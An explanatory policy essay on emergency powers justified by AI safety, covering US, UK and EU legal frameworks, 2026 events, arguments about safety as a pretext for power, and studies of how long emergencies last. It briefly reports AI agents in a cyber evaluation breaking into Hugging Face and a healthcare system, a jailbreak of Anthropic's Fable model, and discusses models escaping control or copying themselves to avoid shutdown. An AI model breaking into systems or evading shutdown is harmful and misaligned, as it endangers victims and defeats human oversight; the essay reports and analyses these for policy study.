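# Emergency Powers Justified by AI Safety: How to Judge, Limit and End Them

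## What emergency powers are and why AI has brought them into question

An emergency power lets officials act faster or go further than ordinary law allows, on the grounds that there is an exceptional danger. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that nine in ten constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, and that at least 137 countries formally activated such powers by declaring a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

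Governments usually justify emergency powers by war, natural disaster or epidemic. In 2026 American politicians began to propose AI as another ground, after AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own) entered computer systems without permission. When a government says that an AI danger requires exceptional action, someone, such as a legislator, a judge or the ministry lawyer drafting the order, has to decide whether to allow it, on what terms and for how long. Refusing may leave a dangerous system running while a legislature debates, but agreeing may let officials shut down a company or a line of research on evidence that nobody else has seen.

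### The four stages

An emergency power begins when an official finds that a danger exists. The official then issues a declaration or order, which turns the finding into legal authority. Agencies use that authority to write rules, block sales or take property. The authority lasts until a set date arrives, a legislature or court ends it, or the official gives it up.

A recent American case about electricity equipment shows the sequence. On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). He found an "unusual and extraordinary foreign threat" from equipment produced abroad, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency* (2026). The order generally prohibits or puts conditions on buying or installing certain foreign-made grid equipment, including critical software. It delegates the power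 to the Secretary of Energy, who must publish the rules and identify the risky equipment. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do every year without a vote in Congress.

AI differs most from older emergencies in how hard it is to check the finding that a danger exists. Anyone can see a flood, and an engineer can open a suspect power inverter and look for hidden radios. A finding that a model could attack a banking system, or escape its developer's control, may rest on the developer's own tests or on secret ones. An executive order of June 2026 directed three federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026). There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, but a legislator or judge without clearance can't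 check a finding that depends on them.

### How emergency powers differ from other law

Ordinary regulation sets standing duties for a class of companies, and a regulator enforces them through a known procedure with a right of appeal. An emergency power shortens some of that procedure so that the government can act faster.

Security statutes fall in between. They let the executive act quickly on national security grounds, sometimes against a single company, without declaring an emergency. For someone judging an AI measure, these statutes deserve at least as much attention as declared emergencies, because there is no state of emergency to expire and often no annual review.

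Governments can also get results without a binding order. The June 2026 order asked developers to share certain new models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving other partners access. RTTNews' *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the administration's still unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system.

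### Existing powers that could reach AI

The table lists seven legal frameworks. Of the first two, the National Emergencies Act governs emergency declarations, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is one of the statutes that a declaration can activate.

| Law | Who decides | Trigger | What it permits | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president | A declaration of national emergency, a term the Act leaves undefined | Nothing by itself; it activates powers in other statutes, which the president must name | Lapses after a year unless the president renews it; the president can end it sooner, as can a joint resolution of Congress, which the president may veto |
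| IEEPA (1977) | The president, usually acting through the Treasury or Commerce | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Blocking or regulating transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | With the underlying emergency, though some asset freezes can continue |
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | The president and the agencies he delegates to | A need of "national defense", which includes protecting critical infrastructure; most powers need no declaration | Putting government orders ahead of other customers', allocating materials, lending and buying, demanding information from industry | Most of its authorities expire on a date that Congress has repeatedly extended |
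| US Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department, under the president's authority | National security or foreign policy grounds; no declaration | Licence requirements for exports of goods, software and technology, including release to foreign nationals inside the country | No general expiry; a control lasts until Commerce or Congress changes it |
| US state disaster statutes | The governor | A disaster or the threat of one, often including any "man-made" event | Varies; often suspending regulatory statutes, restricting movement and commandeering property | Varies; in Pennsylvania after 21 days unless the legislature extends it |
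| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004), Part 2 | The King in Council on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | An emergency, present or about to occur, that threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security, and that existing law cannot meet in time | Regulations that can do what an Act of Parliament could, including requisition and bans on movement or assembly | After 30 days at most, or sooner if Parliament does not approve within seven days; ministers can make new regulations |
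| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission | A suspected breach, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | Demanding documents, evaluating a general-purpose model, requiring its provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fines | Standing powers with no expiry; the EU courts can review decisions |

Legislators wrote only the last of these with AI models in mind. To use the others, officials have to apply older wording to AI, and some of that wording fits badly.

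A president who declares an AI emergency can order a company to switch off its model only if he names a statute that gives him that power. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, has catalogued well over a hundred powers that a national emergency declaration can make available, and they are very specific. For example, the Communications Act lets a president close radio stations in a national emergency, but it allows control of wired networks only during war or the threat of war.

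IEEPA is the most flexible of these statutes, but it applies only to threats with a substantial foreign source. It fits poorly with a model that an American company trains in California, unless the government describes the danger as foreign theft or use of the model. Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from the Act. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Courts have not settled whether the trained parameters of an AI model count as informational material.

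In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report the results of their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). A year later, the incoming administration revoked its predecessor's AI policies, according to Mondaq. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to turn a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

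An episode from November 2026 suggests how far the Act might stretch. The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to make the chipmaker Nvidia reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act gives no explicit power to appoint anyone, but one of the newspaper's sources, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*, said the government could have forced Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would have hurt its sales. The Pentagon denied that the conversations took place, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht*, and it is unclear whether anyone put the idea to Nvidia. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what officials intended, but better evidence that the government could use its power over a manufacturer's production schedules as leverage for other demands.

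Export controls can be applied to AI with less reinterpretation, because they routinely cover software and technology. In June 2026, the US government applied them to models made by the AI company Anthropic. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's work under the 2018 Act from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review of agency decisions. A company therefore has fewer ways to challenge an export control than an ordinary regulation.

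State governors may hold the broadest emergency powers on paper. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), which proposes limits on governors, notes that many state statutes were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. Their definitions of an emergency are loose enough to cover an AI incident, and the powers they grant are not specific to software. California's government evidently considers its present law insufficient. In November 2026 it proposed a new power to halt a model immediately if officials have compelling evidence that a catastrophe is close or that people are in serious danger of losing control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and officials would have to rescind it once the imminent danger had passed. The legislature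 would have to create this power.

The British Act defines an emergency by its effects, whatever the cause. Its definition of damage to human welfare includes disruption of communications, money, energy and health services, so an AI-driven attack on hospitals could qualify. The emergency must be present or about to occur, so a belief that some future model will be dangerous would not be enough. No government used this part of the Act in its first two decades, even for COVID-19.

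The EU powers are ordinary regulation, but they belong in the table because they include ordering a model off the market, which can be as drastic as an emergency order. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use them from August 2026. Anyone proposing an emergency power over the same models in Europe should explain why these powers would be too slow.

### When a state may suspend rights

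Human rights treaties add a separate limit. Some allow derogation, which means that a state formally and temporarily suspends some of its human rights obligations in a public emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty that most states have joined, allows this only when the emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed it. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires, be consistent with the state's other duties under international law, and not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The state must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

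Some rights stay in force whatever happens:

- the right to life
- freedom from torture, from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and from medical experiments without consent
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract
- freedom from punishment under retroactive criminal law
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

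Freedom of expression, peaceful assembly, privacy and freedom of movement are missing from that list, and an AI emergency measure would most likely affect these rights. A state can often restrict them without derogating. The ICCPR's article on expression, for example, permits restrictions that are provided for by law and necessary for national security. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has said that not every disturbance or catastrophe threatens the life of the nation. A forecast of catastrophe some years away would be hard to fit under Article 4, even if it came from serious forecasters. The treaty constrains the United States less, because the Senate approved it on the understanding that individuals could not enforce it directly in American courts.

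### The incidents and the speech of 2026

Attacks by AI agents in 2026 made these legal questions practical. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports a speech in which Senator Sanders said the Australian prime minister had disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent hacked into his country's healthcare system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies as the background to California's proposal.

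In that speech, given on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, Sanders called AI a national emergency. He cited the break-ins, the threat to jobs and privacy, and warnings from AI researchers that the technology could end human life. He also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, though these do not by themselves show that AI was the cause. The speech changed no law, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI had not moved since it went to a committee in September.

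The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that the speech invoked no legal power but objected to its emergency framing. It described the alarm as the latest in a long series, from alarms about "thinking machines" in the 1950s to those about GPT-2, a 2019 language model that now looks basic. It argued that requiring prior government approval would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst. It also argued that if politicians call the present situation an emergency, the public may not listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack.

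The historical argument is the weakest of these, because earlier alarms about AI were mostly predictions, whereas AI agents in 2026 did break into other people's systems. The warning about crying wolf is stronger, though the commentary cites no evidence that premature alarms have weakened responses to later ones. Sanders was also asking Congress to legislate, which is the ordinary route. The more immediate risk, raised in Cato's earlier article, is that talk of catastrophe makes people accept emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. That article cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought it significantly or moderately likely.

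As far as the public record in early December 2026 shows, no president had declared a national emergency over AI itself. Legislatures were considering new powers instead. On 19 November, three members of the House of Representatives had published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post on AI governance. Its summary does not specify what evidence would meet that standard.

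## Weighing the argument that safety language can cover a power grab

People who want emergency powers over AI often describe a choice between continuing at the present pace and accepting a large risk of catastrophe, or slowing down and waiting longer for the benefits. Critics answer that slowing down requires somebody with the power to make others slow down, who may use that power for something else. On this view, nobody can tell whether slowing down is safer without knowing how the government would do it.

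Written out in full, the critics' argument has four premises:

1. A measure against AI danger gives officials control over who may build, sell or use AI systems.
2. Few outsiders can check the finding of danger behind the measure, and the words that describe the danger are loose enough to cover other things.
3. Some official, now or later, will want to use that control against rivals or critics, or to stay in office.
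4. So much will depend on AI that whoever controls it could be very hard to remove.

The measure therefore adds a risk of lasting, unaccountable rule, which anyone approving it should weigh against the catastrophe risk it removes. The premises don't support many critics' further conclusion that the added risk is larger, because none of them gives the size of either risk.

The argument has four versions, which differ in who misuses the power and when. Officials may use a danger they never believed in as a pretext. They may believe in the danger but later use the measure for other purposes. They may pass the power on to a worse government. Or companies may shape the measure to keep out competitors. Distinguishing these versions helps because proof that a minister is sincere rebuts only the first.

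### Deliberate pretext

Peter Thiel, a technology investor who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir, has given the most dramatic version of this argument. Since 2025 he has lectured and written about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world near its end. Thiel expects this figure to win power by promising to prevent disaster. "You talk about existential risk nonstop, and this is what you need to regulate," he told the New York Times, according to *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account by his friend Lonsdale. In a passage quoted in the magazine Arc, Thiel says this would work because people who are terrified of a world war will accept peace on any terms, without thinking hard about the details.

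One can accept that last claim without accepting the theology, since fear of a large danger may well make people examine the remedy less carefully. *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, an otherwise hostile column by d'Ancona, also reports Thiel's modest request that discussions of existential risks include the risk of a one-world state.

Thiel's 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things is more pointed. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's Antichrist as now a technocrat who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination. In this account, AI safety researchers unwittingly help him by building the treaties and regulatory systems that a later ruler would need. The ruler in Thiel's story therefore uses safety as a pretext, but most of the people in it believe what they say.

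Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Thiel's interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but he could still be right, and AI companies that warn about AI have interests too. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if supporters of AI regulation serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss any version of regulation in good faith. Both a ruler planning a takeover and an honest official facing a real danger would talk about safety, so a legislator can't tell from that talk which of them is asking for the power.

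Thiel's case also seems to depend on a low estimate of the danger. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that sets out his reasoning as premises, he holds that AI won't be very transformative and that regulating it would reduce badly needed growth. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it harder to treat the danger as imaginary, though they don't settle how transformative AI will be. His view that AI won't be very transformative is also in tension with the fourth premise above, because if AI turns out to be a fairly ordinary technology, control over it won't keep anybody in power for long.

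### Gradual extension of a sincere measure

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, argued in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026) that terms in safety laws such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. He made the argument after the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing certain military uses of its models. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If a developer trains a model to refuse unconstitutional orders, they could ban the model as an autonomy risk.

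Besides these hypothetical examples, Patel gives a real one. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting nearly every phone record in the country, reasoning that some might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme, which ran for years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. The vague wording made this possible without anyone having to invent a terrorist threat, and the court's approval was little protection because its interpretation of the law was secret.

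Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a power with narrower wording. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, takes the regulation of aircraft as his model. Any AI model above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

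The government could block a model's release if the assessment pointed to unacceptable risks. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

This would deal with most of Patel's examples. An official could not lawfully block a model for criticising tariffs, because neither persuasion nor a general threat to national security is on the list. But "loss of control" is very close to "autonomy risk". An official could still argue that a model that refuses orders is out of control, unless the statute distinguishes refusing a task from, say, copying itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. The essay doesn't specify the protections against favouritism, though preventing abuse would depend heavily on them.

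Amodei also writes that governments may need more aggressive measures, perhaps relatively soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. He may be right, but a legislator who votes for a power covering four risks should expect a request for more power and decide beforehand what evidence would justify it.

Patel would rather ban specific destructive uses, such as launching a cyberattack, and pass separate laws that limit what the government may do with AI. Bans on specific uses leave officials much less room to pick their targets. They work best when a person has chosen to do the harm. No person chose to carry out the Hugging Face attack, and it happened even though cyberattacks were already illegal. Patel admits that some regulation is probably inevitable, and that he doesn't know how to design a system that wouldn't tempt a government to abuse it.

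### Inheritance by a worse government

Control of a measure can pass from the people who asked for it to people they would never have trusted. The economist Bryan Caplan examines the most extreme case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He attributes the end of totalitarian government in the Soviet Union and Maoist China to succession. New leaders moderated their policies, largely because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no other countries to compare it with, so Caplan thinks it could last much longer.

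Caplan expects countries to unite democratically to deal with problems too large for any one of them, and thinks the union might later turn totalitarian. He finds it particularly frightening that "overblown doomsday worries" could be their reason for uniting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that every world government would begin as a democracy, and that if it went wrong, no free countries would be left to act as a safety valve.

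Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one remains. He says these numbers are guesswork. They show how closely he connects tyranny with centralisation, but they are not evidence for the connection.

His argument applies most strongly to proposals for a world authority over AI. It is weaker against a national power of limited duration, because other countries, elections and courts would remain. The ordinary problem of succession would also remain, because a careful governor who can order a shutdown will eventually leave office, and the successor will have the same power. The risk is greater where elections and courts are already losing their independence, so the same draft law could be acceptable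 in one country and reckless in another.

Caplan concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he doubts the premise, because he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. The law professor Ilya Somin, commenting on the chapter, argued that people who want precautions against unlikely environmental disasters should also want them against unlikely political ones. That seems right, and by the same reasoning, someone who worries about totalitarianism because of a 5% guess about the next thousand years can't dismiss AI catastrophe as speculative.

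The best reply to the worry about inheritance is that the next government will still have power even if no law is passed. Dean Ball, a policy writer who describes himself as predisposed to sympathise with the Trump administration's decisions, makes this case in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He wrote it after the government applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A few days after Anthropic released a model called Fable, officials learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, and when it didn't, they barred access for everyone who was not a "U.S. person". Anthropic couldn't check which of its users were U.S. persons, so it had to withdraw Fable worldwide.

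The president's order earlier that month had disclaimed mandatory licensing, so Anthropic was free on paper to release Fable, Ball writes. He compares this to a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, whose government one day bans a medicine indefinitely. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration must base a refusal on reasons listed in a statute, explain it in writing and face appeals that can end in court. With AI, Ball found no text to analyse and no policy to criticise. He wants Congress to pass a law that binds the government as well as the industry.

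Ball repeatedly says that important facts are unclear, including how serious the jailbreak was and exactly what officials asked for, so his account of motives is his own interpretation. But the lack of a published explanation supports his argument, because the kind of statute he wants would have required one.

Patel starts from evidence similar to Ball's and reaches the opposite conclusion. He points out that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two laws that Congress had written for other purposes, and asks why anyone would give the same government a system built specifically to control AI. Which of them is right depends on how the new law changes the government's existing powers. If Congress creates a licensing system with written reasons and appeals but leaves officials free to use export controls for the same purpose, they can avoid those checks by using export controls instead. Ball's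 argument holds for a statute that removes such alternatives, or at least makes them harder to use.

### Use by companies against competitors

A large AI developer can afford testers and lawyers that a small one can't. Officials who lack expertise will often turn to large developers for advice on the rules, and the advice may favour procedures that those developers already follow. Economists call the result regulatory capture. These developers don't have to exaggerate the danger, because a rule can reduce a real risk and keep out rivals at the same time.

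It is hard to infer a company's motive from its support for regulation. Patel, who opposes most of the regulation that Anthropic wants, accepts that the company's reasoning makes sense. Safety work takes money and time, so a company that does it alone falls behind competitors that don't. A developer that asks for binding rules on everybody may want to be careful without falling behind, to burden its rivals, or both. The details of a proposal are a better guide to its likely effect. Amodei's threshold of computing power would spare developers of smaller models, but a new competitor that crossed it would have to pay for testing before earning much from its model.

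Two pieces of evidence from the Fable episode point in different directions. Anthropic released the model with a safeguard that secretly worsened its answers to people researching frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. Ball calls this unfair, and the company quickly backtracked. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of trying to hurt its rivals, but researchers at rival companies were presumably among those affected. The company used a safety measure to hold back other people's AI research without any help from the state.

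Days later, the government took action against Anthropic, one of the companies that had campaigned hardest for AI regulation. Evidently, a developer can ask for government intervention without being able to control what form it takes. This counts against the simplest account, that safety rules are a tool of the leading companies. Companies on good terms with the government of the day may still get easier treatment.

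### How much control safety might require

The powers discussed so far have been fairly limited, such as blocking the release of a model. Bostrom has asked whether safety might require much more. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

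He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

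Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one and could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. To stop them, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch each attempt during its preparation. Bostrom imagines all citizens wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software classifies what they are doing and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's output.

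*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first point is little reassurance if a few thousand people are enough to cause one. The second is fair, but governments would probably also need considerable powers to stop development.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and gives no verdict on whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. He accepts that it could protect despotic governments from rebellion, and he describes a system built in advance and kept on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism". He considers it anyway because a reliable system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to act. He adds that a well-designed system begun in a calm period might prevent a worse one from being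 built during a crisis. That could happen, but only if the careful builders or equally careful successors stay in charge, which the argument about inheritance gives reason to doubt.

Current AI fits the example of the easy bomb only partly. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a government can supervise a few companies and data centres and leave everybody else alone. This approach stops working if the danger comes from models that anyone can download and run.

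Advocates of strict control over AI chips sometimes compare them, misleadingly, to uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can guard it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips directly do an enormous variety of legitimate work, and nobody has yet demonstrated a technical method that picks out the dangerous uses while keeping nearly all the others private. Controls as strict as those on uranium would therefore reach far into ordinary business and private life. Export licences and identity checks on large buyers intrude much less, and the differences between chips and uranium are no reason to reject them.

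Some people would intervene earlier. The computer scientist David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, believes that human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Mattila, a sceptic of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, interviewed him and reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. Krueger has suggested that the most robust way to end the AI race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips.

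A general halt would be less open to abuse than licensing in one respect, because officials would make fewer decisions about which companies may proceed and so have fewer favours to hand out. But they would still need strong powers to enforce the halt, and existing chips would become more valuable to whoever held them, including governments.

### The risk of leaving things alone

Amodei argues that companies can take power even if the state takes no new power, a possibility the critics' argument can obscure. He cites the East India Company and American corporations of the late nineteenth century as companies that captured a state or behaved like one, and he doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. He also warns that a government could entrench its power with an automated drone army, which would obey unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse. The government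 would not need an AI safety law to do this.

Patel agrees up to a point. He would find it unacceptable for a private company to be the only one able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and perhaps take over the world. He opposes broad state control because he expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry. His position has the unusual merit that evidence can change it. If only one or two companies remain near the frontier, his case against state control becomes much weaker by his own account.

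A catastrophe could itself lead to authoritarian rule. Bostrom thinks that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A limited measure that prevents a disaster may also prevent the far harsher powers that would follow. The right comparison is therefore between the risk of authoritarian rule with the measure and the risk without it.

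### Working out the trade-off

A calculation can show what the two sides have to disagree about. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a control regime cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, but adds a risk q of lasting authoritarian rule. Count the loss from catastrophe as 1 and the loss from authoritarian rule as L. The regime then avoids an expected loss of 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and it adds an expected loss of q × L. The two are equal when

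q = 0.06 / L

If q is smaller than this, the regime is worth having. (The formula ignores the small chance that both disasters happen.)

| Loss from authoritarian rule (L), with catastrophe as 1 | Break-even q | Years until the added risk reaches that level, at 0.2% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12% | 64 |
| 1 | 6% | 31 |
| 2 | 3% | 15 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 8 |

The value of L depends on what someone expects authoritarian rule to be like. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put L above 1. Someone who expects people to overthrow the regime after a few decades would choose a much lower figure.

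The answer is just as sensitive to the danger itself. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and thinks the regime would halve it. With L at 1, this person should accept an added risk of authoritarian rule of up to 25%, compared with 6% in the table. So two people can have the same opinion of governments and still disagree about the measure.

The last column of the table concerns duration. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an official seriously abuses the power. The chance of at least one abuse in n years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% over five years and 45% over 30. Safeguards that halve the yearly chance would lower the 30-year figure to about 26%, while ending the power after five years would limit the risk to about 10% even without better safeguards.

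Most abuses would not lead to lasting authoritarian rule. If one in ten did, the yearly risk would be 0.2%, the figure used in the table. With L at 2, an emergency regime that seemed worthwhile when it began would stop being worthwhile after about 15 years.

This assumes the regime delivers its full benefit no matter how long it lasts. If the danger continues, though, letting the power expire gives up some protection. An early end makes most sense when the danger falls faster than the temptation to abuse the power, for example once companies have fixed the software flaws that a new model could exploit. The yearly risk of abuse is also unlikely to stay constant, since it could jump when a new government takes office.

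Nobody knows the true values, so the calculation can't settle how a legislature should vote. It does show that the risk of abuse counts against the measure, and that its drafters can lower that risk through the wording, the safeguards and the duration. It doesn't support the idea that all state action on AI safety is a pretext. Almost any useful public power can be abused, including the power to quarantine the sick, so a critic who calls a particular order a pretext needs evidence about that order.

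## Finding out how long emergency measures last

In the break-even calculation, the case for a control regime depends partly on how many years it stays in force. Officials who ask for an emergency power usually promise that it will be temporary, and many emergency measures do end, including most of those that governments took against COVID-19. Critics often answer that temporary powers never end, which is closer to the truth for some of the measures that most resemble what a government might do about AI. American presidents, for example, relied on emergency authority to control exports of technology for about 28 of the 35 years up to 2018.

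### What can outlast an emergency

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015 and ended it on 1 November 2017. Two days before the end, President Macron signed a law that put versions of the main emergency powers, such as house searches and limits on a suspect's movements, into ordinary law. Parliament gave those provisions an expiry date, extended it, and then made them permanent in 2021. The formal state of emergency lasted about two years, but versions of some of its powers are still in force.

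A third thing can also remain, which is the practice or institution that officials built with the power. Each needs its own measurement.

| What may persist | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formal declaration | Start and end dates in an official register | A government may replace one declaration with another on the same subject |
| The power, once legislators copy it into permanent law | Comparing the statutes before, during and after the emergency | The wording changes, so somebody has to judge whether it is still the same power |
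| The practice or institution | Staff, budgets, numbers of orders or searches, data that agencies keep | Agencies keep many of these figures secret |

A measure can last a long time without outlasting its purpose. The United States has had a national emergency in force over North Korea since 2008, partly because of the country's nuclear material, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons. To show that a measure has lasted too long, one also has to show that the danger has passed. This is fairly easy for a hurricane but very hard for terrorism or cyberattacks, which have no obvious end.

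### Whether emergencies damage democracies

Researchers who compare countries have mostly studied whether emergencies damage democracy, and less often how long they last. The two questions are connected because a government that has weakened its courts and parliament will find it easier to keep its emergency powers.

In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that their democratic attributes were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The second edition of the working paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the rise presumably comes from changes to the data coding or the statistical model. The association looks substantial in both, but its exact size evidently depends on choices that reasonable researchers can make differently.

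Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year (an invented number), its chance under a state of emergency would be about 6.4% on the first estimate and 7% on the second. Most years under an emergency would still pass without a decline starting.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examines how often governments break their own constitutions by declaring an emergency unlawfully, ignoring the limits on their powers during it, or keeping it going for longer than the constitution allows. It identifies 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to violate the constitution than democratic ones.

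That figure is a poor guide to how long emergencies last, because one can continue for decades without anyone breaking a rule. The study also found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, a puzzling result for a safeguard. This may be because a stricter constitution gives a government more rules to break.

The most detailed comparison is Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, which covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. All five had been democracies for at least 15 years in a row before they declined. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the research describes three ways in which emergencies contributed:

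- governments used formal emergency powers
- they used other laws and decrees that had the same effect
- they described ordinary political measures as urgent and necessary

Turkey shows how emergency powers can outlast the emergency declaration. After a failed coup in 2016, the government declared an emergency that lasted until 2018. The government purged the civil service, courts and universities, closed media outlets and arrested people on a wide scale. While political activity was restricted, the country amended its constitution to move power from parliament to the president. When the emergency ended, President Erdoğan could govern by decree under the amended constitution.

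From 2015, Hungary's government declared a series of emergencies, some of them overlapping, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. It often took powers unrelated to the crisis it had declared. A researcher who timed each declaration separately would miss most of this pattern.

In South Korea, by contrast, an attempt to impose martial law failed within a night. President Yoon declared it on 3 December 2024, banned political activity and told soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Members of the public, parliamentary staff and some hesitant soldiers stopped him, and he lost his office. The Israel Democracy Institute considers it too early to judge the full consequences.

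### Why these studies can't settle what causes the decline

The five-country study can show how leaders used emergencies, but not how often emergencies lead to decline, because the researchers chose only countries that had declined. Similarly, a study of only heart attack patients can't show how often smokers have heart attacks. The researchers acknowledge that many democracies have gone through emergencies without breaking down, and that democracies can break down without emergencies.

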